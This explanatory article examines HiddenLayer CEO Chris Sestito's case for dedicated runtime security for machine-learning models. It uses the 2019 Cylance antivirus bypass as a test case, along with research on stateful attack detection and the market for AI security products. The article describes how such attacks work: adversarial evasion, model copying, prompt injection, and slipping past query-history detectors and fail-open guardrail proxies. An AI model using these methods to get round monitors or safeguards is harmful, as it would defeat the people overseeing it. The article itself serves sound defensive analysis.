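# Chris Sestito's case for dedicated security tooling for deployed machine learning

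## What is Sestito's argument, and does the 2019 Cylance incident support it?

Chris "Tito" Sestito is co-founder and chief executive of HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security products for AI systems. He argues that deployed machine-learning models need their own attack detection and response, as laptops and servers have, and that the people who build the models should not be solely responsible for providing it. He dates the idea to 2019, when two outside researchers fooled the core model in an antivirus product made by Cylance, where he then worked.

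A model here means a program that learned its behaviour from data, such as a fraud detector or a chatbot. It is deployed once customers, staff or other software start sending it inputs. Sestito's usual comparison is with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches what programs do on laptops and servers, raises alerts, and can block or isolate a threat. EDR can do this without noticing that someone is sending a fraud detector odd payments to find out which ones the detector lets through.

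Sestito started as a malware analyst at US Foods and then spent about five years at Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019. In an April 2023 interview with Andrew Monaghan on the podcast Sales Bluebird, he agreed that he had finished there as director of threat research, but a few minutes later said he had been vice president of research and intelligence at the time of the attack. The show notes in Metacast's *HiddenLayer* (2023) give his title as director. After Cylance he ran data science at Agari and engineering at Qualys, both security companies, moving each time with his colleagues Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns. The three launched HiddenLayer in 2022. Sestito was still its chief executive in September 2026, when Arghire (2026) quoted him in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

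### The bypass of July 2019

Cylance's product used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, announced that they could get malware classified as safe by adding harmless text from a program the model already rated as safe. Specialists call an input altered this way an adversarial example. HiddenLayer uses the broader term inference attack for studying a model's responses to learn how to fool or copy it.

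The trick's reported success rate varies by source. In Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Ashkenazy and Zini reported that it worked on all ten of the top malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, covered the bypass in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). That note gives a reported rate of about 85% and Cylance's own figure of 50% from internal tests. The difference hardly matters to someone defending a network, because an attacker who fails half the time can try another file. The centre concluded that "attacker effort to find a successful bypass would be low" at either rate.

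BlackBerry Cylance (2019) responded on 21 July. The company denied that this was a universal bypass and said the technique got past one of its anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It said it had already fixed the scoring that ran in its cloud and would send new software to customers' machines within days. For the fix, engineers added tamper checks to the parser, the component that reads a file and extracts the features the model scores. They also changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

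The CERT Coordination Center dates the patch to 21 July, three days after publication. But on 7 September, Skylight's Ashkenazy and Zini wrote that the trick still worked on the home edition and that they had not been able to verify the fix to the business edition.

### The argument

Sestito told Monaghan that once the dust had settled he and his co-founders saw a problem coming for everybody who puts machine learning into a product. His reasoning comes mostly from that interview, with some additions from Genealogy of Cybersecurity's *Innovation Sandbox Winner, Hidden Layer, on ML System Attacks and MITRE Atlas*, another podcast he recorded in 2023. It runs roughly like this:

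1. Anyone who can use a product can probe the model inside it. Sestito's example is a fraud detector: a criminal with stolen card numbers makes carefully measured payments, sees which ones go through, and learns where the model draws the line. With enough questions and answers, an outsider can also train a copy of a model that took its owner years to develop.
2. The security tools that companies already own do not inspect models. Antivirus programs skip model files, Sestito said, and EDR does not react when a downloaded model launches hidden code on the machine that loads it. By his count HiddenLayer's researchers had found over 500 compromised models on public download sites.
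3. The means of attack are free. He counted 26 automated attack tools on the code-sharing site GitHub in one interview and over 30 in the other, and thought a beginner could use them.
4. Many attacks go unseen. Ransomware comes with a ransom note, but a model that someone is quietly misleading looks the same as it did the day before. And companies that did find out had, in 2023, little legal duty to tell anyone.
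5. Data scientists "should not have to be concerned with security", and security staff should not have to become data scientists in order to protect a model. Sestito expected the pattern of cloud computing to repeat itself, with technical teams choosing the first protective tools and the security department taking over the job soon afterwards.
6. Security teams therefore need a separate tool, made for models. HiddenLayer's version watches a model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack.

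The claim about unseen attacks is hard to test, because few cases would be public whether attacks were going unseen or were simply rare. Sestito supports it with his company's own experience. He said that HiddenLayer was helping organisations after attacks, and that its first paying customer, a financial firm worried about account takeovers and fraudulent payments, knew that someone was abusing its models. He didn't name any of them, which is normal in the security business but means that outsiders can't check his account.

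MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes better evidence. It describes how two people in China fooled the facial-recognition check on a local government's tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million. The model they attacked was deployed and exposed to outsiders.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the first five premises, even if they are all true, because a company could respond by building tougher models instead of monitoring the ones it has. Sestito addressed this in the second interview. He said that hardening a model is invasive and makes it more expensive, and that a company with many different uses for machine learning would need a different fix for each. A monitor that looks only at behaviour can cover them all. That is a reasonable commercial argument, but it is more about cost and convenience than about which method stops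 more attacks.

### Testing the argument against the incident

Several facts about the July 2019 incident support Sestito's argument. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the work took two people about a week, including the time to write it up. Cylance learned of the bypass when the public did, because Skylight gave no advance notice. If Ashkenazy and Zini had sold it to criminals instead, it is hard to see what would have alerted the company. The CERT Coordination Center warned in its note that the researchers' approach would probably expose similar weaknesses in other security products that rely on machine learning. It expected no easy solution, and judged that the features left in Cylance's model after the patch "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

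HiddenLayer's retellings go further. Malcolm Harkins, the company's chief security and trust officer, signed a letter to the US standards agency NIST that describes a "serious, real-world" attack in which "the attackers" evaded detection wherever Cylance was running (HiddenLayer, 2024). In a March 2025 podcast, he called the people responsible "threat actors" and said the founders spent months on the response (ReversingLabs, 2025). The letter links to Skylight's own post, so he clearly means the 2019 incident.

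The public record describes something much milder than an attack on customers. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, its label for researchers' demonstrations, and reserves "incident" for cases like the tax fraud. The CERT Coordination Center thanks Skylight for publishing. Neither organisation mentions any criminal use of the bypass. Skylight did have critics at the time over how it disclosed the bypass. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called its failure to warn Cylance first completely irresponsible. Ashkenazy defended the decision by saying he did not consider the finding a software vulnerability.

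"Months" and "three days" are easier to reconcile, because a company can ship a first patch in three days and then work on the underlying weakness for months. Skylight's September update suggests that at least one edition was still waiting for a fix. Harkins also said that the episode damaged customers' trust in BlackBerry and lost it some renewals, which would not appear in a technical note. But he had left Cylance by then, so he is passing on what others told him about the length and consequences of the response. BlackBerry Cylance also had a strong incentive in 2019 to play down the bypass, while HiddenLayer has a strong incentive to play it up because it presents the incident as its founding moment.

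Harkins makes two further claims that matter more for the argument. The first, in the letter to NIST, is that Cylance had a strong security team, several compliance certificates and better-than-usual controls, and that "NONE" of them (his capitals) mitigated the attack. He had been in charge of those controls as Cylance's chief security and trust officer, so he is well placed to know what they were.

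This is probably true, but it shows less than he wants it to. Most of the controls he lists guarded Cylance's offices, networks and cloud systems, and the researchers didn't need to break into any of those. They bought a copy of the product and studied it, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), so a certificate for handling card payments safely could not have helped. Stronger evidence for Harkins's side is that Ashkenazy and Zini also ran the disguised malware on a machine with Cylance's product switched on, and the product failed to stop it as it ran. But in a notice to its resellers, reproduced in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, BlackBerry Cylance urged customers to turn on the product's memory protection and script control in blocking mode, so the company evidently thought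 ordinary defences could still help.

Harkins's other claim, from the 2025 podcast, is that runtime protection, meaning a monitor on the working model, would have let Cylance detect, disrupt or prevent the event. That depends heavily on where the researchers did their work. MITRE's entry records only that they "had access to" the software. Vice reported that they bought a copy, which largely settles where they worked, and Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they picked Cylance partly because it was easy to download.

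A monitor in Cylance's cloud could have seen the probing only if the researchers' copy of the product sent its queries there, and no public account records that it did. A monitor built into the product would have been running on a computer that the researchers controlled and could have disconnected from the network. MITRE says that attackers can prepare some attacks offline and that these are therefore "difficult to mitigate". Sestito himself explained in Genealogy of Cybersecurity that an attacker may copy a model in order to rehearse out of sight, then launch an attack that is already sure to work.

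A monitor might have noticed disguised malware when it reached a real customer, because the file would have been stuffed with text that did not belong in it. This is the plausible version of Harkins's claim. But the monitor would have been a second line of defence and would not have stopped anyone from discovering the bypass. It also seems very similar to the tamper check that Cylance's engineers added to their parser that same weekend. Nobody has published a test of a monitor against the 2019 bypass, so "would have prevented" is a guess, though possibly a good one, and Harkins works for a company that sells monitors.

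Cylance's repair does not fit Sestito's argument well. The company solved its immediate problem by changing the model and the code that feeds it, which is the hardening that Sestito told his interviewer he does not love. The outside experts of 2019 did not ask for a new kind of product either. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as on the network or the mail server, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules (older methods that look for known malicious code) alongside machine learning. Skylight recommended the same mixture. Ashkenazy thought that products that relied less on AI, such as those of Symantec and Trend Micro, were not at risk from this kind of bypass. These experts concluded that a model should not be trusted on its own, while Sestito concluded that it needs a dedicated tool to protect it. The two conclusions are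 compatible, since such a tool is one more layer, but an antivirus company in 2019 could have followed the experts' advice in full without buying anything like HiddenLayer's product.

### Whose job is it?

In his line about data scientists, Sestito says that a company's data science team should not have to secure its models without help from the security team. This is easily confused with the claim that a business renting a model from an outside supplier, such as OpenAI, should not rely on that supplier to defend it, but someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

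The claim about departments is sensible if read loosely, but taken literally it conflicts with what happened at Cylance, where, according to Harkins, "the threat research and data science team" made the repair. Sestito says he ran both sides of that work. The CERT Coordination Center wanted developers to do more security work, and told them to test their models against three well-known kits for generating adversarial examples. HiddenLayer sells security training for data scientists, and told NIST in a letter that organisations need to provide such training. "Should not have to be concerned with security" is therefore a slogan, and the working position is that data scientists need some knowledge of attacks while somebody else monitors for them.

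The claim about suppliers is harder to find in Sestito's own words. He comes nearest in the two 2023 interviews, when he warns that a model from a public download site may carry malicious code, so the buyer has to check it. That warning is about tampering, and has little bearing on whether a reputable supplier can protect its own model once customers are using it. The clearest statement of the claim is in an unsigned June 2026 article in HiddenLayer's *Learn from our AI Security Experts*, about a White House memorandum on AI in national security. According to the article, AI security tools "should operate independently of any single model provider", because government agencies use models from many sources and need to be able to check all of them in the same way. This is the company's position, and presumably that of Sestito, its chief executive. The 2024 letter to NIST is somewhat at odds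 with it, since it recommends that customers ask their vendors what runtime protection they provide.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has expressed a similar view. In October 2026 he argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task, as The Next Web reported in "Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks". Microsoft has a financial interest here, since Arghire lists its venture fund among HiddenLayer's investors.

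The Cylance incident illustrates a problem between businesses and their suppliers more than one between departments, although HiddenLayer seldom presents it that way. Every business running the antivirus in July 2019 depended on a model it had not built and could not retrain. These businesses had to wait for BlackBerry Cylance to send a fix, and the CERT Coordination Center told them not to rely on the fix alone, because it was unclear whether it would stop similar attacks. In the meantime, the protection they could add themselves was a mail filter or network monitor from another company.

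## How does machine learning detection and response work, and how far does the endpoint comparison hold?

HiddenLayer launched its first product, machine learning detection and response (MLDR), in July 2022, modelling the name on endpoint detection and response. *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022), posted on the company's website that October, explains how it works.

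### One query through the product

MLDR has two parts: a client that the customer installs beside the model, and a detection service in HiddenLayer's cloud. For example, a bank might use a model to score card payments. When a payment arrives, the bank's software converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that the model can process, and the model returns a score. The client sends copies of the vector and the score to HiddenLayer, whose service searches the traffic for signs that somebody is probing the model. If it finds any, it sends an alert to HiddenLayer's dashboard or to the security software that the bank already uses. The alert carries a tag for the matching entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. A security analyst reads the alert and can pass it on to the data scientists.

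Avendano lists four responses. The bank can slow or block a user's queries. It can also alter the returned scores to mislead anyone probing the model, redirect suspicious traffic to study the attack, or leave the decision to a person.

A patent application that HiddenLayer filed four days before the launch describes a version in which the client is a proxy, a program that sits between the user and the model. The proxy holds back the model's answer until the cloud service has calculated an "attack score", and substitutes a different answer if the score is above a threshold. This can stop an attack in progress, but the user has to wait for the check.

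The service's method for calculating the score is secret. Avendano says only that it combines rules of thumb with machine learning. Prosecution Insights' *Detecting and Responding to Malicious Acts Directed Towards Machine Learning Model* (2026) reproduces a 2026 rejection of the application in which a US patent examiner objected to the same gap. The examiner compared the filing to one that describes a system for turning a patient's symptoms and test results into a disease risk score but doesn't explain which symptoms point to the disease.

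Neither the rejection nor the company's granted patents show whether the detector works, because patent examiners don't measure how many attackers an invention catches. The rejection is not final, and it concerns what a patent filing must disclose. Patent Leaderboard's *Chris Sestito* lists a granted patent from March 2024 with almost the same title as the rejected application, and HiddenLayer (2026) counted 39 granted patents in all that September.

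### Monitoring, hardening and scanning

Like Sestito, Avendano objects to the cost of hardening, and adds that hardening can make a model slower and less effective. Retraining after every attack is expensive too, and the next attacker can start again on the new version. Avendano also expects a monitor to catch attacks early, because most begin with unusual queries.

HiddenLayer sells a separate model scanner because monitoring queries doesn't protect against a model file that is dangerous before anyone queries it. Sestito described the scanner on Sales Bluebird as "like an antivirus for models". It inspects a file for malicious code before a company loads it. It can also record the approved state of a model the company built itself, and later check that the version in use still matches. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering, since some organisations, according to Sestito, build a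 new model for every customer every night.

Sestito's 2023 count of over 500 compromised models online is therefore a reason to buy the scanner but is irrelevant to MLDR. He didn't say how many files his team had examined, so the count doesn't show how common the problem was.

### The demonstrations of October 2022

To show what MLDR was for, HiddenLayer's staff attacked four models with freely available tools. They got malware past a malware classifier, fooled an image classifier and a fraud model, and copied a model. Avendano reports an alert from the product in only one of these cases.

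The attack tool, MalwareRL, makes a small change to a malicious program that leaves it working, submits it to the malware classifier, and uses the score to learn which changes help before trying again. With the MLDR client in place, this set off "a flurry of alerts" about a possible inference attack. Repeated automated queries are fairly easy to detect, though, and Avendano doesn't mention any ordinary traffic mixed in with them. The test shows that the product could flag this attack, but it doesn't measure how often the product would raise false alarms.

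For the other three attacks, Avendano describes only how a defender could detect them:

- **Image classifier.** Changing a single pixel made a model misjudge whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. A monitor could look for large batches of almost identical images.
- **Fraud model.** A monitor could measure the distance between inputs from the same user over time, because this kind of probing often relies on tiny changes.
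- **Model copying.** A monitor could compare the attacker's flood of queries with the usual pattern of traffic.

The post gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of the four, and no independent test of HiddenLayer's detectors appears to be public. The entry *HiddenLayer AISec Platform* in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools is not an endorsement, since the OECD states there that it does not vet the tools it lists.

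### Detecting an attack from its history

The method Avendano suggests for the fraud model closely resembles one that academics published three years earlier. That research and its follow-ups are the best public evidence on how well this kind of detection performs.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) considered an attacker who can query an image classifier but can't look inside it in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker has to change an image slightly, check the label, and change it again, often thousands of times. This long run of nearly identical queries looks suspicious even though each query looks innocent on its own.

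Chen and colleagues' detector stores each user's recent queries. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. For each new query, the detector finds the *k* most similar earlier ones, where *k* is set by the defender, and averages the distances to them. If the average falls below a threshold, it flags the query, and the operator can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of harmless images arriving in random order, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. On a standard collection of small images, the detector easily caught the leading attacks of the time. It also remained effective against attackers who disguised their queries to look unrelated.

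Chen and colleagues' detector could not catch an attacker who develops an input on a substitute model and sends the real model only the finished version. They therefore combined the detector with a form of hardening that trains the model to resist such inputs. Avendano, by contrast, presents monitoring as the alternative to hardening.

*Blacklight* (2020) pointed out other weaknesses in the 2019 detector. It reset itself after each detection and flagged only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could get through. Blacklight's own detector compares each query with those of all users.

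Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, then evaded Blacklight by modifying a known attack. They also observed that harmless traffic can resemble an attack, since a security camera sends one nearly identical frame after another. They therefore added a second check, which looks for links over time between the model's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which links the scores in a way that scores for camera footage should not be. In their tests, the new detector caught up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42%, respectively, for earlier detectors.

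Some of the difficulty is probably unavoidable. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attackers but also more innocent users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on what a broad class of these detectors can achieve.

### How many alerts would be real?

When attackers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real alerts, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 5 of whom are attackers, and its detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 legitimate users and only four or five attackers.

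- Real alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are real: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 ≈ 4%

Whether 4% is good enough depends on the response. An analyst could investigate 105 accounts, and finding four or five attackers might be well worth the time. Blocking all 105 automatically would lock out 100 honest customers.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alerts that are real to about 31%, while catching every attacker would barely change it. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real even if the detector caught every attacker. Lee and colleagues' 6% does not apply exactly here, because they tested sequences of queries, not users. Without HiddenLayer's own rates, a buyer can't calculate this share for MLDR before trying the product.

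### The comparison with endpoint security

Sestito told Monaghan that MLDR looks at behaviour in a way "very similar to how EDR works on an endpoint". The comparison is fair as a description of the parts and people involved.

| | EDR | MLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | On the laptop or server | Beside the model |
| What it records | Program and network activity | Inputs and predictions |
| Alert | Often tagged with an ATT&CK technique | Tagged with an ATLAS entry |
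| Who handles it | Security analysts | Security analysts, then data scientists if needed |
| Response | Block a program or isolate a machine | Block a user, alter a score or redirect traffic |

The comparison is weaker here because MLDR often has less direct evidence of an attack. EDR can record a program encrypting a company's files, which is harmful in itself. A query to a fraud model is just a payment, and often the only suspicious thing about it is that it resembles other payments. MLDR therefore has to infer attacks from statistics more often than EDR does, which makes false alarms harder to avoid.

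The detector may also be open to the same kind of attack as the model it protects. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight by making similar queries that its shortcut for comparing queries failed to match. Endpoint security partly shares this problem, as Cylance found out in 2019, so the difference is one of degree. HiddenLayer has an advantage here because its detector runs in the cloud, where an attacker can't take a copy apart.

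Avendano gives this secrecy as a reason for the design, but earlier in the same post dismisses "security through obscurity" as a losing battle. Some secrecy is reasonable, and Lee and colleagues also hide their detector's random choices from attackers. But an attacker can learn about a hidden detector by noticing which queries get an account blocked. To make this harder, Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account.

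EDR also has the advantage of location. Malware eventually has to run on the machine it is meant to damage, which is where the sensor is. But someone attacking a model can do nearly all the work on other machines.

### Language models and agents

HiddenLayer later extended the idea to language models and renamed it AI detection and response (AIDR). An undated HiddenLayer datasheet adds leaks of personal data and prompt injection to the list of threats. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

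This changes the detection problem, because one message can be enough for an attack. There may be no history of similar queries to examine, so the detector has to judge the text itself. Chen and colleagues used query histories partly because judging inputs one at a time had proved so difficult, although they worked with images. HiddenLayer's granted patent, *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, covers a machine-learning model that labels a prompt as malicious or harmless, or assigns it to a type of attack. The customer's system can then block the prompt, rewrite it or block the sender.

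HiddenLayer's *Endpoints and Modes of Operation* describes two ways customers can connect AIDR. A "prompt analyzer" returns a true-or-false verdict and leaves the customer's application to act on it. A proxy sits between the application and the language model and enforces the rules itself.

In the second arrangement, the security service can fail, and traffic must then be either blocked or let through unchecked. TrueFoundry, whose gateway software can send traffic to HiddenLayer for checking, lets customers choose between the two. An earlier version of the connection let traffic through by default. TrueFoundry also skips the check on a model's answers when the application streams them, or displays them as the model produces them.

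Some public evidence shows how well such detectors work, but it doesn't cover HiddenLayer's. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector. At its default setting, PromptGuard caught about 23% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. With false alarms held to about 1%, it caught 13%. At those rates, a detector would on average find fewer than one of the five attackers in the invented example and still produce 100 false alerts. Newer products may do much better. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* tells buyers to expect a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, and warns that public test datasets have limitations.

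In March 2026 the company moved on to AI agents, models that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending email. Its Agentic Runtime Security reconstructs what an agent did in a session, lets analysts search those records, and can block an action or remove sensitive data. In the announcement by HiddenLayer (2026), Sestito said a compromised agent could do damage "far faster than any human could intervene". That is a good argument for automatic blocking, but it also means that no analyst sorts the real alerts from the false ones before an action is blocked, as one could in the 2022 design.

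Agent Harness Security, a product for agents that write software, followed in August 2026. HiddenLayer's *Secure the AI Harness Behind Autonomous Agents* names Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot as examples. The harness is the software around the model that gives it files, tools and memory. Purewal (2026), in *Agent Harness Security*, explains that the product connects to hooks, the points at which a coding agent lets outside software inspect what it is doing. The product records prompts, commands and file reads, and analyses the whole session. A malicious instruction hidden in source code, for instance, may do nothing until the agent runs a command later. The product can block that command only if the coding agent's maker allows it to. Otherwise it can only report what happened.

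False alarms are a particular worry with coding agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared guardrails (filters on a language model's inputs and outputs) and found that they commonly misclassified harmless requests to review code, a kind of material coding agents handle constantly.

These products bring HiddenLayer much closer to ordinary endpoint security, since EDR already records file reads and commands on a developer's computer. Purewal responds that existing tools can show that a command ran but can't easily show why the agent chose it. CrowdStrike, a large EDR company, agrees that older tools leave a gap and now sells its own product under the AIDR label. It also calls the endpoint the most important place from which to secure AI. If that is right, the comparison with EDR works better for coding agents than it did for fraud models, but a company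 that already has EDR may prefer to buy the extra protection from the same supplier.

### Does HiddenLayer see the customer's data?

HiddenLayer originally promised, in *Startup emerges from stealth mode after raising $6 million in seed funding* (2022), that MLDR "does not require access to raw data or algorithms". Avendano explained that the client sends only vectors and that HiddenLayer cannot reconstruct the original input from them.

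This was doubtful for some kinds of data even then. Chen and colleagues describe the usual vector for an image as height times width times number of colour channels, which means it contains the colour values of every pixel. Anyone who has those values in order and knows the image's dimensions can redraw the picture. Avendano calls the vectors "anonymized" but doesn't explain what the client does to them.

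The promise fails for text in the cloud version of the product. TrueFoundry's list of what it sends to HiddenLayer includes the user's messages, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the results that tools return and the requester's identity. HiddenLayer's documentation says the company will retain prompts and outputs sent to its cloud service and use them to improve its products. Yet the front page of that documentation still advertises protection "without necessitating access to private data or models", and the AIDR datasheet says the product observes only vectorised inputs.

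Customers can still get something close to the original promise by running the software on their own machines. In the default "hybrid" mode, HiddenLayer receives the detections and keeps the text that triggered them, unless the customer turns this off. A false alarm can therefore send an innocent user's message to HiddenLayer. In "disconnected" mode, the software sends nothing to HiddenLayer.

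## What did the 2023 RSA award show, and has the market agreed since?

In April 2023, nine months after launching MLDR, HiddenLayer won the Innovation Sandbox, an annual contest for young security companies at the RSA Conference in San Francisco. "That validation means everything to us," Sestito said in the RSA Conference (2023) announcement. The judges mostly validated his choice of problem, because the published rules did not require anyone to measure how well a product catches attacks.

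### The contest

Under the rules in RSA Conference's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox and Launch Pad 2023 Contests Now Accepting Submissions*, a company needed a product less than a year old, under $5 million of revenue in 2022, and at least one client who had tested or bought the product. Ten finalists each got three minutes on stage before five judges: two investors, a Microsoft executive, the head of a security company and an independent researcher. Dark Reading's *HiddenLayer Nabs Most Innovative Startup Crown at RSAC* (2023) lists four criteria: the problem, the originality of the solution, the strength of the team, and whether the market had validated the approach ("is the company making money?").

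Sestito pitched on Monday 24 April (Dark Reading gives the 25th), opening with a deepfake video of himself telling the judges not to vote for HiddenLayer. It was an effective, dramatic opening, but MLDR protects models and would not have helped against a deepfake, which deceives people. *Growing Societal Need for AI Security Propels HiddenLayer* (RSA Conference, 2023) reports that he also argued that protecting AI will be a bigger need for society than securing operating systems. Later market data can't settle such a large claim because it has no date or measure.

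Christopher Young, the judge from Microsoft, explained the choice by saying HiddenLayer was "holistically working on THE problem we're going to face in the next few years". His reason mainly concerns the first of the four criteria.

The rules did call for a "sound approach" and a product the company could demonstrate live, so the judges presumably considered whether MLDR could work. But a demonstration the company prepares itself is a weak test, and there is no mention of a stronger one. Barmak Meftah, one of the two investors on the panel, described the judging in Dark Reading's *I Was an RSAC Innovation Sandbox Judge*. The judges spent "untold hours" watching pitch videos, and Meftah advised future contestants to cover the problem, what makes their solution unique, the size of the market and their early sales. He didn't mention testing any of the products by attacking them.

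The research firm Forrester sends analysts to the contest every year. Its *Insights From The 2023 RSA Conference* (2023) called the result "not surprising", because interest in generative AI had made the security of machine-learning models a hot topic. HiddenLayer had launched before ChatGPT, with a product that its staff demonstrated on malware classifiers, image classifiers and fraud models, so some of the enthusiasm in the room was probably about a different kind of AI from the one the company had set out to protect. In *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025), Forrester complained that nobody outside the panel could tell how much weight the judges gave to the quality of the pitch, the size of the market or the innovation itself.

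Young was Microsoft's executive vice president for business development, strategy and ventures, and his duties included identifying investments through its venture arm, according to Microsoft's *Christopher Young*. That September, Microsoft's venture fund, M12, co-led a $50 million investment in HiddenLayer with Moore Strategic Ventures. These facts don't show that one led to the other.

### Did security chiefs start buying?

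Sestito made a more testable claim on Sales Bluebird a couple of weeks before the contest. He said roughly 80% of the people HiddenLayer was doing business with already worked in security at their companies, and he expected that "a year from now" model protection would be something a chief information security officer "buys just like any other security solution".

His investors expected much the same. Todd Graham, a managing partner at M12, wrote that security chiefs had healthy budgets they could redirect to new threats, while data science budgets could be thin. Graham (2023), *Why we invested in HiddenLayer’s vision of creating safer AI application*, added that companies consistently see defending a working model as the security department's job. HiddenLayer (2023) cited a survey it had commissioned from Forrester, in which 80% of respondents wanted to invest within 12 months in a product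 to manage the integrity and security of their models.

The company's later surveys suggest that this didn't happen on schedule. In March 2025, HiddenLayer reported from a survey of 250 IT leaders that 76% of organisations were still debating which team should control AI security, and only 32% were using a technology solution against threats to their AI. The 2023 and 2025 surveys asked different questions, so the drop from 80% to 32% doesn't measure how many companies broke their promises. Still, if only a third of companies had any such technology nearly two years after the prediction, security chiefs were not yet buying it the way they buy antivirus.

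The 76% figure is weaker evidence, because a company can still be arguing about who is in charge when its security chief buys the tool. It does seem to conflict with Graham's statement about whose job this is. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Graham was writing only about defending a model in use and had conceded that companies disagreed about who owns "responsible AI" more broadly. On the podcast with ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer's Malcolm Harkins listed the contenders as data science, IT and security, and said the International Association of Privacy Professionals had found the same thing a year earlier. He described accountability as "all mucked up" beneath the committees that companies had set up to deal with AI.

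A year later, little had changed. HiddenLayer (2026) reported a 73% rate of internal conflict over ownership, a change too small to mean much in samples of 250. It also found that 34% of organisations worked with an outside partner to detect threats to AI, and that more than 40% had given AI security less than 10% of their budget.

The publicity for CyberBytes' *BlackHat 2024* (2024), a podcast Sestito recorded that year, credits the RSA award, among other things, with helping security chiefs get "permission to buy". This hints at the same slowness, since they wouldn't need an award to get permission for an ordinary purchase.

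### The growth of 2026

In September 2026, HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round led by Delta-v Capital, with M12 investing again. The round brought its total funding to over $155 million, by Arghire's count. The company said its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed more than 50 new customers, in fields including banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals, airlines and defence. Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, an investor in the company, took this as a sign that security teams had concluded that AI "needs its own category of protection".

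HiddenLayer did not say what the revenue had grown from, and a tenfold rise is much easier from a small base. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported in *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026) that recurring revenue had reached the tens of millions of dollars. If that is right, a more than tenfold rise means it started below $10 million. At $30 million today, for example, it would have been under $3 million in 2025.

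The growth is evidence of demand, but also evidence against the date Sestito gave. More than two years after his prediction, HiddenLayer was still earning very little from the idea that had won it the industry's best-known startup prize. CFi.CN also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026, up 83% from 2025. HiddenLayer's share would be at most 3.5%.

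One customer is more informative than the other 50. HiddenLayer says it supports "a leading frontier model provider" in securing more than 700 million weekly users, but it doesn't name the provider or describe the work. A company that builds frontier models could presumably write its own detector, so if it pays HiddenLayer to watch live traffic instead, that is about the strongest endorsement Sestito's division of labour could get. But the provider may only be paying for occasional test attacks, which would be very little evidence about monitoring.

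### A product or a feature?

While HiddenLayer was growing, larger security companies were buying its competitors. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight such purchases in the 18 months to autumn 2025. Forrester put the total at more than $2 billion, though the prices it lists, several of them estimates, add up to about $2.5 billion.

| Buyer | Company bought | Price | Purpose, according to Forrester |
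|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch an AI security line |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million | Validate AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Add AI governance to its network platform |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | Guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | AI detection and response |
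| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | Monitor the use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defend models as they answer queries |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million | Extend risk management to AI |

Protect AI was probably the closest match to HiddenLayer. Palo Alto Networks (2025) described it as securing machine-learning applications and models, and promised protection "from development to runtime". HiddenLayer's scanner and monitor together cover roughly the same range.

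Pangea is the more interesting case because it was the runner-up in 2023. At the time it sold ready-made security functions that developers could plug into their applications, and was not an AI security company. Shlomo Kramer, the judge who runs Cato Networks, praised it for addressing the "central category of security". By September 2025, when CrowdStrike agreed to buy it, Pangea was selling guardrails for generative AI. CrowdStrike did not disclose the terms, but the Wall Street Journal reported a price of $260 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025).

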